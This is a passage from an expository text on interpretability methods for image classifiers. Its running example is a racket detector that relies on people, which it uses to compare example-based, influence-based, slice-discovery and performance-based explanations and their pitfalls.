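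where *k* measures the similarity of two pictures. The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many photographs, and the last term discourages prototypes that resemble each other. The method can also display "criticisms", photographs that the prototypes represent badly. For rackets, the prototypes might be a serve, a backhand and a posed portrait, and a criticism might be a racket on a bench.

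Some networks classify an input by comparing it with a set of learned prototypes, which can be whole images or parts of images (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021, *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*). These prototypes determine the label, but, as with concept bottleneck models, the explanation applies only to networks built this way.

### People who come with the data

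Suppose the person's weight in the illustrative model is 0 instead of 0.4, so the score is just the clarity of the racket. A page of racket photographs from COCO would still show people in about 99 of 100 cases, because people appear that often in the collection's racket photographs. It would be wrong to conclude from the page that the detector relies on people.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first looks for attributes that are correlated with a label and then tests which of them the model uses. It assumes that a model uses only correlated attributes, but the toothbrush detector relied on people without any such correlation. Taking the pictures from a separate test set wouldn't solve the problem either because, as Delzer and Bender note, validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

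This mistake is easiest to make with prototypes. If a program chooses them from photographs that annotators labelled "racket", using a similarity measure that doesn't involve the detector, they give no information about the detector. Choosing them from photographs that the detector labels "racket" hardly helps. With COCO's proportions, and the same mix of clear and faint rackets in photographs with and without people, 99.6% of the photographs that the detector labels "racket" contain a person when the weight is 0.4, and 99% do when it is 0.

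Nearest neighbours cannot show whether the racket score relies on the person. In the illustrative model, the distance between two photographs depends on the two activations, racket clarity and person, but not on the weights that turn them into a score. The neighbours are therefore the same whether the weight on the person activation is 0.4 or 0. The real ResNet18 has the same problem because it computes its "person" and "racket" scores from the same 512 activations, which must contain information about people even if the racket score doesn't use it.

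The highest-scoring images depend on the final weights. With a weight of 0.4, only a clear racket with a person reaches the top score of 1.0, so all ten photographs on the page show people. With a weight of 0, about 99% of the top-scoring photographs show people. About 90% of ten-photograph pages would then show people in every picture, so the difference between the models is too small to see.

### Comparing high scores with low ones

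Low-scoring rackets are more informative. About ten in every 1,000 COCO racket photographs show no person. If the detector relies on people, those ten get the lowest scores, 0.3 for a faint racket and 0.6 for a clear one, while any racket with a person scores at least 0.7. If the detector ignores people, faint rackets get the lowest scores whether or not a person is present, and nearly all of these rackets appear with people.

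| Ten photographs on the page | People, if the weight is 0.4 | People, if the weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring rackets | 10 | about 10 |
| Lowest-scoring rackets | 0 | about 10 |
| Highest-scoring photographs without a racket | 10 | about 5 |

The last row is informative because people appear in only 53% of the photographs without rackets. If the detector ignored people, fewer than one page in 500 would show them in all ten pictures. The share of pictures with people on a page has to be compared with the share in the collection it came from, and on a page of top-scoring rackets the two can hardly differ. Low-scoring pictures can also reveal negative patterns, such as a cat that stops the network from detecting a tie. The cat might stand out on a page of the lowest-scoring ties, but never on a page of the highest.

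The comparison can still mislead, because lone rackets differ from held ones in other ways. If the ten lone rackets were half hidden in bags and had a clarity of only 0.2, the detector that ignores people would also give its lowest scores to those ten photographs. To tell the two detectors apart, someone would have to compare rackets of equal clarity or remove the person from a photograph and run the detector again.

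### Photographs that influenced the training

The fourth procedure starts from how the network came to be. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the network without each photograph in turn would be far too slow, so they adapted a technique from statistics:

influence(*z*, *z*ₜ) = −∇*L*(*z*ₜ)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

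Here *z* is a training photograph with its label, *z*ₜ is the photograph whose prediction needs explaining, and *L* is the penalty that training tries to reduce. The formula has three factors:

- The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how fast the training photograph's penalty changes with each of the network's weights. It is close to zero if the network already classifies that photograph correctly and with confidence.
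- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty over all the training photographs curves upwards as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into a shift of the weights. The shift is large in directions where moving the weights costs the other photographs little, and small where it would cost them a lot.
- The gradient ∇*L*(*z*ₜ) converts that shift into a change in the penalty for the photograph being explained.

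If the influence is negative, giving *z* more weight in training would lower the penalty, so *z* helps the network classify *z*ₜ correctly. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* photographs changes the penalty by roughly −influence/*n*.

For a network's final layer and two photographs of rackets, the formula becomes

influence = −(1 − *s*ₜ) · (1 − *s*) · *h*(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *h*(*x*)

where *s*ₜ and *s* are the two racket scores. The last part is a kind of similarity, as with nearest neighbours, but the factor 1 − *s* gives more influence to training photographs that the network handles badly. The illustrative model never had any training, so nothing influenced it. If a trained network produced the same scores, the factor would be:

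| Training photograph | 1 − *s*, if the weight is 0.4 | 1 − *s*, if the weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear racket, person | 0 | 0.4 |
| Faint racket, person | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Clear racket alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Faint racket alone | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Other things being equal, lone rackets would rank as most influential for the detector that relies on people, and ordinary faint rackets, mostly with players, for the one that ignores them. Influence rankings can therefore tell the two detectors apart. But a reader could easily draw the opposite conclusion, because the detector that relies on people is the one whose top-ranked images contain none.

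Koh and Liang showed this dependence on the model with two classifiers that both correctly recognized the same picture of a fish. One was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, working on raw pixels. Its influential training images had pixels similar to the picture's. Among these, fish mostly helped it recognize the picture and dogs mostly hindered it. For the other classifier, a large neural network, the most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, and some pictures of dogs also helped. A page of typical fish would not have shown this difference, because it would have been the same for both classifiers.

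Another of their experiments is closer to the example of the lone rackets. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then made mistakes about many other children. For one such mistake, the four children left in the data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's weights did not make the problem obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

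The racket detector's reliance on people comes from thousands of photographs rather than such a small group, and removing any one of them would change very little. Koh and Liang describe the effect of a whole subpopulation as an open question, because their formula assumes that the model barely changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, has the same reservation about retraining that would change the weights a lot. The estimates can be good for single examples. In a small network with 2,616 weights, they had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after further training without each example.

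### Cheaper approximations

A network with eleven million weights has a Hessian with over a hundred trillion entries, so nobody computes its inverse in full. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, compared the main alternatives:

| Method | How it saves work |
|---|---|
| LiSSA, Arnoldi, EK-FAC | estimate the effect of the inverse Hessian |
| TRAK | compresses the gradients and uses a simpler substitute for the Hessian |
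| TracIn | omits the Hessian and adds up products of gradients from several points in training |
| GradCos | uses only the trained network and measures the angle between the two gradients |
| Representer points | retrains the final layer so that its score splits into one part per training image |
| DualDA | replaces the final layer with an SVM, whose score splits in the same way |

LiSSA, the method Koh and Liang used, took 35 minutes to explain one animal photograph, even when restricted to the final layer. DualDA, which Yolcu and colleagues propose, needed at most four milliseconds after some preparation.

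The approximations don't all depend on the model to the same degree. GradCos computes

cos(∇*L*(*z*ₜ), ∇*L*(*z*))

and ignores the lengths of the gradients, which prevents badly classified photographs from dominating every list. But in the final layer, the gradient for a racket photograph is −(1 − *s*) · *h*(*x*). Once its length is ignored, only the direction of *h*(*x*) is left, and GradCos becomes a nearest-neighbour method that would give the same answer whether the person's weight was 0.4 or 0. It needs gradients from earlier layers, which do depend on the final weights, to avoid this.

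DualDA writes the score as a sum over the training photographs:

score(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ · *h*(*x*ᵢ) · *h*(*x*)

The coefficient λᵢ is positive or zero for photographs labelled "racket" and negative or zero for the others. If one activation is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise, its weight in the score is the sum of λᵢ over all the training photographs with people. For that weight to be zero, the coefficients for photographs of people without rackets have to cancel those for photographs of players. The strongest positive examples would show people whether or not the weight is zero, so a reader also needs to see the negative examples to tell the two cases apart.

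In an example from Yolcu and colleagues, an attribution map for a photograph of a wolf showed, surprisingly, that the eyes and snout counted against the label "wolf". The training images with the strongest positive contributions showed wolves in grass or leaves, and those with the strongest negative contributions showed foxes with similar faces. The fox images were needed to explain the map, because the network had apparently associated this kind of face more with foxes.

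### Tests with planted patterns

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not cows. The trained ResNet18 often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, since it can't highlight a missing square. According to GradCos, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares.

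That result is weaker than it looks, because the squares were already in the sheep photographs and a random selection of those photographs would have shown them too. Bacha and George got better evidence by calculating how the GradCos value changes with each pixel of the training photograph and mapping the result. The map highlighted the square instead of the animal. As they added the square to more of the sheep photographs, accuracy on ordinary sheep fell and the square's importance in the maps rose.

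These maps depend on the photograph being explained. For a training image with a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test photograph showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. In a separate test on small pictures, Bacha and George kept only the most influential 20% of a training image's pixels and trained the network for one step on the reduced image. The penalty for the test picture fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. If a classifier misses a racket shown on its own, such a map could indicate whether an influential photograph of a player mattered because of the racket or the player.

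Yolcu and colleagues found much less encouraging results for most methods. They planted a shortcut in photographs of animals and measured how highly each method ranked the training images responsible for it. DualDA got a perfect score, representer points got 0.2, and all the others, including GradCos, failed almost completely. DualDA is their own method, reported at its best setting, but that doesn't explain why the others did so badly. GradCos may have looked better in the sheep experiment because finding any sheep was enough to find a square. Yolcu and colleagues also compressed GradCos's gradients to save memory, which may have made it less accurate.

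Even a list that contains the right images can be hard to reproduce or check. Bacha and George were disappointed with ordinary influence functions, whose lists tend to contain the same mislabelled or unusual images for many predictions. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that small changes to the training data can significantly alter the rankings. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) point out in *quanda* that if you check a list by removing a photograph and retraining the model, random variation between training runs dominates the result in practice.

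One response is to attribute the pattern to something larger than a single photograph. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divides training into ten stages and estimates how much each contributed to a spurious correlation in a classifier of celebrity faces. This can identify when the network learned the pattern, but only if someone already knows what the pattern is. Shubham, Sastry and Ap (2026), in *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution*, found that spurious features can also distort attribution scores. They therefore add a written description of the bias to help choose which training photographs to delete. This again requires naming the pattern, though an AI model can write the description from a small set of images. Retraining without the chosen photographs improved accuracy both on average and on the worst-performing group.

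### Guessing what the pictures share

Examples are attractive mainly because nobody has to name the feature first. SPIRE and TCAV can reveal that a detector relies on tennis courts only if somebody has outlined or named them, whereas a page of photographs can show the courts to someone who didn't suspect them. The photographs are also real, without grey boxes or generated backgrounds. People are used to reasoning from familiar cases, as Bacha and George note, so they need no technical introduction to a page of photographs.

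Ten tennis photographs may all contain a player, a court, a net, white clothing and bright sunlight, and the detector might rely on any of these or on none. Yolcu and colleagues write that attribution to training data identifies the influential images but not why they matter. A reader who already suspects that the detector relies on people will notice the people in the photographs, but may miss an unexpected cue even when it is in every picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that rankings of training images were among the methods that had difficulty detecting patterns nobody had suspected.

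Maps drawn on the training images rule out some possibilities, but they show which regions matter, not which features within them. To separate the remaining possibilities, a reader needs photographs that contain only some of the features, such as a player holding a racket indoors or an empty court with a racket on the ground. COCO has very few such photographs, so even a good method may have too few contrasting examples to show whether the detector relies on the player, the court or the racket.

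## What does a performance-based explanation show?

A performance-based explanation gives success rates instead of a page of photographs. For the racket detector, someone sorts test photographs by whether they contain a racket and whether they contain a person, then measures how often the detector is correct in each group. Because the groups are already named, the reader doesn't have to guess what their photographs have in common, but still has to judge why the detector does worse in one group than in another. Reliance on people is only one possible reason.

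### Accuracy in the four groups

Plumb and colleagues found that their detector labels 86.6% of Both images correctly, but only 41.2% of Just Racket images. They summarize the differences between groups with two numbers:

recall gap = accuracy on Both − accuracy on Just Racket

hallucination gap = accuracy on Neither − accuracy on Just Person

Recall is the share of rackets that the detector finds, and the recall gap is 45.4 points. The detector hallucinated, meaning it detected a racket that wasn't there, in 0.5% of Just Person images and in no Neither images, so the hallucination gap is 0.5 points.

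Combined with the rough sizes of the groups in COCO, these figures give the errors to expect in 10,000 photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 300 | 86.6% | 40 |
| Just Racket | 3 | 41.2% | 2 |
| Just Person | 5,100 | 99.5% | 26 |
| Neither | 4,600 | 100% | 0 |

Overall, the detector is right about 99.3% of the time. Lone rackets account for only 2 of the 68 errors, so nobody would notice the problem from the overall figure. A hallucination gap of half a point still matters because Just Person is such a large group. It produces 26 of the errors, or about 38%, close to the roughly 40% that Plumb and colleagues report.

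COCO has very few lone rackets, and the researchers added pictures from Google Images to small groups until each had at least 30. With 30 pictures, the true rate behind the 41.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%. Even 59% is far below 86.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, pictures from a web search may differ from COCO's in ways unrelated to people, such as including more product photographs.

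### The balanced distribution

To measure performance where people are no guide to rackets, Plumb and colleagues define a balanced distribution, a hypothetical mix of photographs in which rackets are as common as before but

P(person | racket) = P(person | no racket) = 0.5

In 10,000 such photographs there would be 150 in Both, 150 in Just Racket, and 4,850 in each of the other two groups. Weighting the classifier's accuracy on each group by the group's new size gives the expected result, so nobody has to collect the photographs. The share of rackets detected falls from 86% to 64%, and the number of errors rises from 68 to 133. This calculation assumes that the kinds of photographs in each group stay the same.

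The choice of 0.5 is a convention. Plumb and colleagues considered using the companion's overall frequency instead, but for some pairs this would change the mix drastically. For example, COCO has about three fork images with a dining table for every one without, and this alternative would change the ratio to one with a table for every nine without.

SPIRE's repair moves the training data towards balance by adding edited copies of Both images. It covers the person in δ copies, which join Just Racket, and covers the racket in another δ copies, which join Just Person. The number δ solves

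|Both| / (|Both| + |Just Person| + δ) = (|Just Racket| + δ) / (|Just Racket| + |Neither| + δ)

The left side is the share of photographs with people that contain a racket, and the right side is the share of photographs without people that contain one. With the numbers in the table, δ is about 255 and both shares become 5.3%. Half of the edited copies contain a racket, so a grey box does not help the network predict the label. The program then retrains only the part of the final layer that produces the racket score. Because too many edited pictures could harm accuracy on real ones, the researchers also tried smaller fractions of δ.

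In the comparison with edited representations, grey boxes shrank the racket detector's recall gap by just under a third and its hallucination gap by about a quarter, averaged over all decision thresholds. Accuracy fell on Both and rose on Just Racket, as expected if the detector relied less on people.

Results for the other patterns varied. Across all 29, the two gaps shrank by an average of 14.2% and 28.1%, and average precision on the balanced distributions rose from 46.2 to 47.3, but it fell by 0.4 points on COCO's original mix. The repair was far more effective for a classifier that relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, raising its balanced average precision from 48.9 to 83.2.

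A smaller gap is not always an improvement. Plumb and colleagues point out that a method could close the gap by making the detector as bad on Both as it is on Just Racket, so they report performance on the balanced distribution alongside the gaps. In the illustrative model, raising the threshold above 1.0 closes the gap completely because the model then detects no rackets.

### The same gap without reliance on people

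Suppose that 63 of every 100 rackets are faint in Both and also in Just Racket. The illustrative model detects every racket in Both, because even a faint one scores 0.7 beside a person. In Just Racket, it detects only the clear ones, which score 0.6 and make up 37 of every 100. Its recall gap is therefore 63 points, the same as its flip rate.

The version that ignores people and scores only clarity can show the same 63-point gap. If all rackets beside people are clear and 63 of 100 lone rackets are faint, it detects 100% of the rackets in Both and 37% of those in Just Racket. It misses only the faint rackets, which happen to be common in photographs without people.

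The table compares the two models by their accuracy and by how many labels change, per 100 photographs, when someone adds or removes a person:

| Model | Faint rackets in Both | Faint rackets in Just Racket | Accuracy on Both | Accuracy on Just Racket | Changes after removing the person from Both | Changes after adding a person to Just Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 | 63 | 100% | 37% | 63 | 63 |
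| Original | 0 | 63 | 100% | 37% | 0 | 63 |
| Clarity only | 0 | 63 | 100% | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 63 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 63 | 0 |

The second and third rows describe different models tested on the same photographs. The two models' labels match on every photograph, including those without rackets, so counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish them, however finely the data is divided. Only a suitable intervention can distinguish them. Removing the person changes neither model's labels, because the rackets left behind are all clear. Adding a person to the photographs that have a racket but no person changes 63 of the original model's labels and none of the other's.

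The last row shows the opposite error. The original model still relies on people, but all the lone rackets are clear enough to detect without a person present, so there is no gap. A gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

Accuracy often differs between groups for such reasons. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine medical and other predictions about groups of people. They show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally if the groups' data differ. As a partial remedy, they suggest weighting the test data so that the groups match in the feature that might explain the unequal performance.

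For the rackets, this means weighting the lone rackets so that their clarity matches that of the rackets beside people. The gap then disappears for the clarity-only model, as it should, and stays at 63 points in the first row, where the groups already match. But it also disappears in the second row, where the model does rely on people, because those photographs include no faint rackets beside people to compare with the faint lone ones. The method also requires someone to have thought to record clarity.

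Plumb and colleagues use the gaps only to check the patterns they identified with edited copies. The gaps mostly matched those patterns, tending to be positive where the companion usually accompanies the target and negative where it is usually absent.

The racket detector's 63% flip rate when people are covered makes it unlikely that faint rackets explain the whole gap. Still, the two measurements don't match exactly. If nearly all the flips were lost detections, the model would detect about 24% of the rackets in Both after the people were covered, compared with 41.2% of rackets in photographs that never had people. The grey boxes may themselves make rackets harder to detect, or lone rackets may be easier to see than held ones.

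### Finding weak groups that nobody suspected

All these comparisons start from a suspicion about people. Slice discovery, also called blindspot discovery, searches for weak groups without one. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blindspot as a set of images Ψ, united by an idea that people can understand, for which

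performance(*f*, Ψ) ≪ performance(*f*, *D* \ Ψ)

where *f* is the classifier and *D* \ Ψ is the rest of the data. Most methods compare the images' representations, also called embeddings, and look for clusters with many errors. Their own method, PlaneSpot, would work like this for the racket detector:

1. It runs every test photograph labelled "racket" through the detector and records the 512 activations and the racket score.
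2. It compresses the activations into two coordinates, using a program that keeps photographs with similar activations close together.
3. It adds the racket score, multiplied by a constant, as a third coordinate. This separates photographs that have similar activations but different scores.
4. It fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to the points and chooses their number with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra clusters.
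5. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, and someone looks at the photographs in each cluster and describes what they share.

The ranking multiplies each cluster's error rate by its number of misses, so it could place lone rackets below a larger cluster with a lower error rate. Among 1,000 COCO photographs of rackets, about 10 have no people, and the detector misses the racket in about 6 of those. If these 10 form their own cluster, it scores 0.588 × 5.9, or about 3.5. The other 990 contain about 133 misses, so as a single cluster they would score 0.134 × 133, or about 18, and rank first. If the method instead divided them into ten equal clusters with the same error rate, each would score about 1.8 and the lone rackets would rank first.

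A method that searches for errors can make a classifier look less accurate than it is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If the method returns only the other 10%, someone might conclude that the classifier always fails on such photographs. Similarly, the racket detector finds 86.6% of rackets beside players, but a cluster containing only the ones it missed would make it look like a total failure. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting new photographs that fit the cluster's description, such as "zebras with people", and measuring accuracy on those.

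### Tests with planted blindspots

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues built SpotCheck to measure how often discovery methods succeed on classifiers with known blindspots. SpotCheck generates simple pictures containing squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a ResNet18 to detect whether a square is present. It mislabels the training pictures in a chosen blindspot, such as those with both a square and a circle, but labels all the test pictures correctly. The researchers trained 100 classifiers with one to three blindspots each, and confirmed that accuracy was about 99% outside the blindspots and close to zero inside them.

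They then gave each discovery method the test pictures with squares and let it return up to ten groups. A group matched a blindspot if

|group ∩ blindspot| / |group| ≥ 0.8

and a method had discovered a blindspot if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of the blindspot's pictures. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots discovered, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no blindspot. Besides PlaneSpot, they tested Barlow, which builds a decision tree, Spotlight, which looks for dense regions with a high training penalty, and Domino, which uses representations from CLIP.

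| Method | Discovery rate, simple pictures | False discovery rate, simple pictures | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The last column comes from a similar test on COCO photographs, in which the researchers planted blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in a classifier that detects animals. Although they lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, even the best method discovered fewer than half of the blindspots. They could not measure false discoveries, because a classifier trained on real photographs may also have blindspots that nobody planted.

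Methods did worse when a classifier had several blindspots, often because they merged two blindspots into one group. Most also did worse when more features defined the blindspot. On COCO, blindspots that involved two objects were harder to discover than those that involved one. The racket detector's weak group may therefore be hard to discover, because it is rare and defined by two objects, one of them absent.

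The results may overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose each method's settings using 20 other classifiers with known blindspots, which nobody has for a real detector. Wrong labels are also an unusual way to produce a blindspot. A network trained on them learns to give wrong answers for one kind of picture, whereas the racket detector had correct labels and learned to depend on something that usually appears with rackets. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of weakness are equally easy to find.

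### Describing the groups in words

Each cluster still needs a description of what its photographs share, and many newer methods use language models to provide one. Domino, for instance, retrieves phrases whose CLIP representations are close to the cluster's. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call this approach "slice-then-tag" and object that the clusters often mix several things. They quote descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana" and cite a study by Johnson and colleagues in which such results confused users.

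Their own method reverses the order. A language model proposes attributes that might matter, such as the background or whether something hides the object, and a vision-language model tags every image. The program then measures the classifier's accuracy for each combination of tags. To keep the number of combinations manageable, it discards any with fewer than ten images, as well as any that add more tags to a discarded combination, since adding a tag never makes a group larger. For the racket detector, this rule could discard the group that matters, rackets without people. A test set of 5,000 COCO photographs would include about 150 with rackets, and only one or two of those would have no people.

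Chen, Zhao and Xu distinguish errors caused by the mix of training data, including spurious correlations, from errors caused by inherent difficulty, such as small or partly hidden objects. Both illustrative models miss lone rackets, one because it relies on people (a spurious correlation) and the other because the rackets are faint (an inherent difficulty). HiBug2 looks for attributes related to both kinds of error, but a tag on a weak group doesn't establish which kind of error the model is making there.

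*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the difference between the average representations of correctly classified and misclassified images. It retrieves captions that match this difference, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. For rackets, the captions might describe people swinging at a ball, which would suggest "person" as a hypothesis. The method then checks whether the classifier has a higher error rate on images that don't match the hypothesis.

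They take such a difference to show that the classifier is biased towards the attribute, which would be wrong for the clarity-only model. A similar problem could affect one of their own cases, in which classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays often do worse on patients without a chest tube, the usual treatment. The classifiers may be relying on the tube, but patients without one may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see.

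Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, point out that a high error rate in a group need not mean a systematic failure, because the grouping itself may be faulty. In their method, a vision-language model rates how well each object fits a hypothesis, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person":

match = exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) / (exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) + exp(*z*ₙₒ))

where the two *z* values are the model's scores for answering "yes" and "no". The program keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the match improves. This filters out many badly matched groups but not a confounding feature. If rackets became fainter as people became scarcer, the clarity-only model would show a rising trend for "racket without a person" too.

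To test GH-ESD, the researchers collected errors from several object detectors on about 12,000 images, including COCO photographs. Experts defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The detection test measured precision at 10, the share of the top ten members in each discovered group that were correct. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63, and GH-ESD produced far fewer groups (102 compared with 3,666). But the researchers had replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer, so the test excluded the unrelated errors that the methods would encounter in practice.

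Precision at 10 depends heavily on the test data. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues list 1.00 for Domino, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured 0.53 for it with an ordinary network. A likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where unusual combinations of bird and background are rare, as lone rackets are in COCO. In the official validation images, birds and backgrounds are uncorrelated. In Konforti and colleagues' test, HiBug2 scored 0.25 and Spotlight 0.05.

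The top ten images can also make the whole group look better than it is. In the groups that Domino's 0.53 came from, only about 5% of the images belonged to the known weak group. Someone who looked at the first ten might describe the weak group correctly, but accuracy measured on the whole group would mostly depend on other images.

Two other methods find words from the classifier's responses instead of its errors. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that strongly activate a label, then uses CLIP to find photographs that match them. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only the classifier's output probabilities to generate pictures that the classifier assigns to a label with high confidence, and a vision-language model lists what they contain. A Waterbirds classifier retrained with groups based on these lists reached 88.6% accuracy on its worst group. These words are more direct evidence about the classifier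 than a weak group is. However, generated pictures of rackets would probably include people even if the detector ignored people.

### Is an error report an explanation?

If understanding a model includes predicting what it will do with new images, a report of accuracy by group helps to explain it. Someone who knows the accuracy for the Both and Just Racket groups can predict that the detector will miss many rackets in a shop catalogue. The figures come from ordinary photographs, without grey boxes or generated backgrounds, and cover many inputs at once.

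The objection to a performance-based explanation is that it describes mistakes without explaining them. Two detectors that give the same labels get the same explanation, even if only one relies on people in the image. A detector can also rely on people without making mistakes. On footage of tennis matches, for instance, there may be no accuracy gap to report, although removing a player would still change the detector's answer.

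Konforti and colleagues raise a related objection, that a description written by an outside language model may name something the classifier does not use. Their method, CB-SLICE, works only on concept bottleneck models. It groups the model's errors by their concept scores and reports the concepts that characterize each group. In Waterbirds, one group contained land birds that the model had labelled as water birds. The watery background alone does not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE showed that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for the birds in this group, and almost all the training images with that concept show water birds.

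The same caution applies when using the racket figures to explain a single photograph. The detector finds 41.2% of rackets without people, so the absence of a person can't be the whole reason for any particular miss. The lone rackets it finds must differ in some other way from those it misses, perhaps in size, angle or how much of the racket is visible. Comparing accuracy across smaller groups of lone rackets can help to identify these features, but COCO has too few lone rackets to divide further.

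## How directly does each kind of explanation aim at understanding?

A program can calculate accuracy on a group of photographs, the influence of a training image or the Shapley value of a region. But a reader wants to know whether the racket detector relies on people, and how strongly. The kinds of explanation differ in how much the reader has to guess to get from the calculated quantity to that answer.

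### Objectives, proxies and uses

Chen and colleagues describe this distance with three terms. A method's technical objective is the question it answers, for example which small change to a photograph would give it a different label. A proxy metric measures how well the method answers that question, for example how often the changed photograph does get a different label. A target use case is a specific thing a person needs to find out about a model. In their racket example, it is whether the detector has learned a spurious correlation between two objects that usually appear together. They treat objects that seldom appear together as a separate use case, because few photographs then show whether the output depends on the other object.

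Researchers can evaluate a method on a target use case. For example, they can train some detectors that rely on people in the image and others that don't, show the explanations to data scientists, and count how often the data scientists tell the two kinds of detector apart. But a program that explains a new detector has to optimize a proxy for this test, because scoring an explanation on the test itself requires knowing whether the detector relies on people, which is what the user is trying to find out.

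An explanation can score perfectly on a proxy and still lead a user to the wrong conclusion. For feature attribution, a common proxy is how much the prediction changes when someone removes the features with the highest values. With COCO as the baseline, the illustrative model's Shapley values put the racket first in all 100 Both images, and removing the racket changes the label in all 100, which is a perfect score. Yet a user who looks only for the most important object would conclude that the detector works as intended, although it loses 63 of its 100 detections when the people are gone. Proxies for example-based methods can be even further from the use case. Researchers often test whether a ranking of training images finds corrupted ones, and a method can do that well without showing whether the model relies on people.

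### What the reader still has to infer

For each kind of explanation, the table shows what the reader still has to do to conclude that the model relies on people, and how strongly. Counterfactuals have two rows because searching for a change leaves the reader much more to do than applying a chosen one.

| Kind | What the program computes | What the reader sees | What the reader must still infer |
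|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, by search | the smallest change that alters the label | a photograph before and after | what changed, and whether it matters in other photographs |
| Counterfactual, by chosen edit | how often removing people alters the label | one percentage | that the person's absence altered the label, and not a side effect of the edit |
| Feature attribution | each region's importance to one score | a coloured map per photograph | what the model used in the bright region, whether it affects the label, and how common this is |
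| Concept-based (TCAV) | how often the score rises along a "person" vector | one percentage | that the vector stands for people, and that the effect is large |
| Example-based | the score, similarity or influence of other photographs | a page of photographs | what they share, whether the model uses it, and how strongly |
| Performance-based | accuracy with and without people | two percentages | that people cause the difference |

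*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) draws on psychology to list what people need to make sense of a decision: what in the input affected it, how the model represented that, and what would have happened otherwise (a contrast case). If an explanation omits one of these, readers tend to supply it without noticing, and they may get it wrong.

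Attribution maps identify a part of the input but not how the model represented it. For example, if a map highlights words in a review that praises Mexican food, the reader can't tell whether they matter to the classifier as the name of a country or as a type of food. TCAV identifies a concept the model represented but not the part of the input that activated it. A classifier might represent "whiskers" in a photograph of a cat because of some blades of grass, and a coat on a stand might activate the racket detector's "person" direction. A page of similar training images provides only a comparison.

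A flip rate does well by this standard because it specifies the part of the input (the person) and the contrast case (the same photograph without her). It doesn't show how the detector represents her, so a reader who assumes that the detector recognizes whole people may be wrong, since it might respond only to bare arms.

### Looking, inferring and aggregating

Plumb and colleagues point out that users have to look at each local explanation, infer what it means, and then combine these inferences to find a pattern.

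Suppose someone tries to judge from attribution maps of Both images whether each label would change without the person. Even if every judgement is right, a handful of maps is too few to estimate how often the label would change. If the true rate is 63%, a sample of ten will usually contain four to nine images whose label would change. A sample of 300 narrows the estimate to between about 58% and 68%.

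But examining more maps doesn't correct mistaken inferences. If the user misjudges a fifth of the photographs where the detector relies on people and a fifth of those where it doesn't, a detector with a flip rate of 63% will appear to have a rate of about 58%. A detector that ignores people will appear to rely on them in 20% of the photographs.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, write the usual procedure as

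*x*₁ → MD₁ → HL₁, …, *x*ₙ → MDₙ → HLₙ, and from these to HL(g)

where *x* is an input, MD is the mathematical description that an explanation method returns for it, HL is the reader's high-level interpretation of that description, and (g) marks a general conclusion. The reader interprets *n* times and then generalizes informally from the interpretations. Zhou and colleagues propose generalizing earlier, while everything is still a number:

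*x*₁ → MD₁, …, *x*ₙ → MDₙ, and from these to MD(g) → HL(g)

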